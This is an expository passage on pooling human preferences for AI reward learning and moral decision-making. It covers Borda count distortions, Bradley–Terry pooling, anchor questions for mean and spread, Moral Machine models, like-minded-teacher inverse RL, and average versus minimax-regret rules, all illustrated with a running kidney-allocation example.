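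An example from Noothigattu and colleagues shows that the choice of options can change which one ranks first. Half of a crowd rank five options x, u, v, y, w, from best to worst, and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Borda count puts x first. If the observer leaves u and v out of the questionnaire, Borda count puts y first, although the crowd is still evenly divided between x and y. Including u and v raises x's score more than y's because both halves rank them below x, but only one half ranks them below y.

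Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled reward ranks options by their average value to the crowd if people's departures from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. These conditions don't hold when a few people care intensely about one option. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on university admissions, using feedback from its customers. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for university.

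Suppose 80 per cent of customers lose 1 point from seeing the information and 20 per cent gain 10. Showing it is worth 1.2 points on average, but 80 per cent of the comparisons favour not showing it. If the low-income students gained only 1 point, showing it would be worth −0.6 on average, but error-free comparisons would be the same. No method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data (Theorem 3.4).

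If people make Bradley–Terry errors, their consistency shows something about how strong their preferences are, but pooling their judgements still distorts this information. *The Sign Estimator* reports that the standard pooled fit overweights weak preferences and underweights strong ones. The same happened in the kidney crowd, where the observer underestimated the dependants camp's concern for four dependants.

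### Two questions that reveal the spread

An observer could estimate each option's average reward across the crowd and how widely people's rewards spread around it, instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on comparisons of chatbot responses, some judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The responses themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in reward for the helpfulness judgements and 0.77 for the harmlessness judgements, but only 0.53 when the two sets were combined. The method thus detected that the combined judgements followed different standards.

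However, comparisons alone can't determine the average and the spread. Fang and colleagues assume that the rewards for each option follow a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. The probability that someone chooses A over B is then

Φ((r(A) − r(B))/√(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Adding the same number to every mean leaves this unchanged, and so does multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number. A crowd with large differences in reward and wide disagreement therefore gives the same answers as one with small differences and narrow disagreement. The 0.89, 0.77 and 0.53 don't suffer from this problem, because each is a ratio of variances that neither change affects.

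Fang and colleagues prove that two *anchor questions* about each option fix both numbers. Each question asks whether the option's reward reaches a certain threshold. If τ₁ and τ₂ are the lower and higher thresholds, and z₁ and z₂ are the values of Φ⁻¹ for the shares of people who answer yes, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

For example, an observer might define a moderate claim to a kidney as 2 points and a strong one as 6. If 84 per cent of people say that a patient's claim is at least moderate and 16 per cent say that it is strong, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2. If the figures for another patient are 98 and 2 per cent, the mean is also 4, but the standard deviation is only about 1. If people had instead been asked to compare the two patients directly, they would have split evenly, and the observer could not have detected the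 difference in spread.

This only works if everyone means the same thing by a moderate and a strong claim. Fang and colleagues didn't test that, because they took the anchor answers from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. The method also assumes a normal distribution. If people split into two firm camps, the formulas would still return a mean and a standard deviation, but the mean would lie between the camps and might not match anyone's view.

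### Three models of a crowd

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, describe the Moral Machine's characters by features such as "old", "female" and "doctor", and assume that people choose with logistic noise. Each person in a group has their own weights for these features, drawn from a normal distribution centred on a *group norm*. The distribution also includes correlations between weights, so if people who value infants usually value pregnant women too, someone's answers about infants help to predict their answers about pregnant women.

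Pooling judgements from many people lets a model estimate one person's weights from few answers. In a test on people who had each judged 13 dilemmas, the model was fitted to each person's first eight answers and then predicted the other five. Its predictions improved as the number of people rose from 4 to 128. A model that treated each person as unrelated to the rest did not improve with more people.

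The model's main weakness is that it assumes people's weights follow a single bell curve. In the kidney crowd, the group norm would be 0.4 per life-year and 1.0 per dependant, halfway between the camps. The model could represent the camps as a wide spread in which people who give more weight to life-years give less to dependants, but it would still place most people near the middle. If the observer had only a few answers from someone, the model would pull her estimated weights towards the group norm, which nobody holds.

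The voting system of Noothigattu and colleagues avoids this assumption by fitting each person separately. It then averages everyone's weights, because a car whose brakes have failed has no time to run 1.3 million models. The system treats the average weights as those of a noisy voter and applies a voting rule to the rankings that such a voter would produce. The choice of rule hardly matters. Theorem 4.1 shows that any rule will accept the option with the highest total under the average weights, provided it treats voters alike and options alike and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking. The vote therefore adds nothing to the averaging, which has already settled the disagreements between people.

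They compared the averaged model's choices with the Borda winner among rankings drawn from randomly selected individuals' models. The two agreed in 98.2 per cent of 3,000 test cases with two options and in 95.1 per cent with ten. This shows that the average summarises the fitted models well, but it does not show how well those models describe the people.

Averaging also gives more influence to people who answer more consistently, because their fitted weights are larger. Suppose the life-years camp makes up 60 per cent of the crowd, but its members' answers are twice as noisy as before, which halves their fitted weights. The average weights are then 0.26 per life-year and 0.75 per dependant. Two dependants outscore five life-years by 1.5 to 1.3, although 60 per cent of people favour the life-years.

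Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, make the strongest assumption. They suppose that there is one true weighting and that each teacher's weighting equals it plus random noise, independent across teachers and features. They defend this with an analogy from Rawls. Speakers of a language share a grammar but make mistakes when tired or distracted, and people may likewise share moral rules but apply them imperfectly.

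Even this assumption doesn't guarantee that an observer can find the best action. In the researchers' counterexample, one decision has three possible actions. Under the true weighting, the best action is a compromise that does moderately well on two features, while each of the others does well on one feature and slightly badly on the other. Teachers whose noise favours one feature prefer the action that does well on it, and with suitable numbers each action is best for exactly a third of the teachers. The researchers then add two more features and construct another true weighting that makes a different action best but still divides the teachers into thirds. An observer therefore can't tell which action is best, even with infinitely many teachers.

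The researchers also prove that matching the teachers' average feature totals, as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does, earns about as much true reward as following a randomly chosen teacher. If the noise is moderate, this is close to the best possible reward, though the shortfall can grow with the number of features, and in the worst case no algorithm can do better. For problems with a single decision, they give a method that finds the best action whenever the data determine it, given normally distributed noise and some conditions on the features. In simulations with 500 teachers, this method often found the best action even when most teachers chose a different one.

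Under the like-minded assumption, the kidney crowd's true trade-off would be 2.5 life-years per dependant, and both camps would be mistaken in opposite directions. The observer could find evidence against the assumption by collecting several answers from each person. In this crowd, everyone who puts a high weight on life-years puts a low one on dependants, so the departures from the average aren't independent.

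### Which weights people hold, and how to combine them

How many people hold each weighting is a factual question. An observer who knew that 60 per cent of the crowd belonged to the life-years camp and 40 per cent to the dependants camp would still have to decide who gets the kidney.

One possible rule is to choose the patient with the highest average total. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that the average reward across types of people is the best target for a single system that serves them all, but acknowledges that finding it takes more information about people than anonymous comparisons provide. Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest *regret*, which is how much a group loses by not getting its own best option. The table applies both rules to the three patients from before.

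| Patient | Life-years camp (60%) | Dependants camp (40%) | Average total | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 15 life-years, no dependants | 9 | 3 | 6.6 | 4 |
| B: 10 life-years, 2 dependants | 7 | 5 | 6.2 | 2 |
| C: 5 life-years, 4 dependants | 5 | 7 | 5.8 | 4 |

Averaging favours A, as a majority vote would, while minimising the largest regret favours B. More data about the camps' weights couldn't resolve this difference, because the two rules differ on what is fair to a minority.

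Both rules also assume that a point means the same in each camp. If we tripled the dependants camp's weights, both rules would favour C, but A would still win a majority vote. Even if the larger weights reflect stronger feelings and not just greater consistency, it is debatable whether strong feelings should count for more. Siththaranjan and colleagues think the low-income students' greater need for information about grants should count, but warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

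How an observer combines answers can also affect whether people answer honestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. A member of the life-years camp who wants A to win, and sees B as the main rival, could falsely claim to prefer C to B. This would lower B's score, but an observer who took her answer at face value would overestimate how much she cares about dependants.
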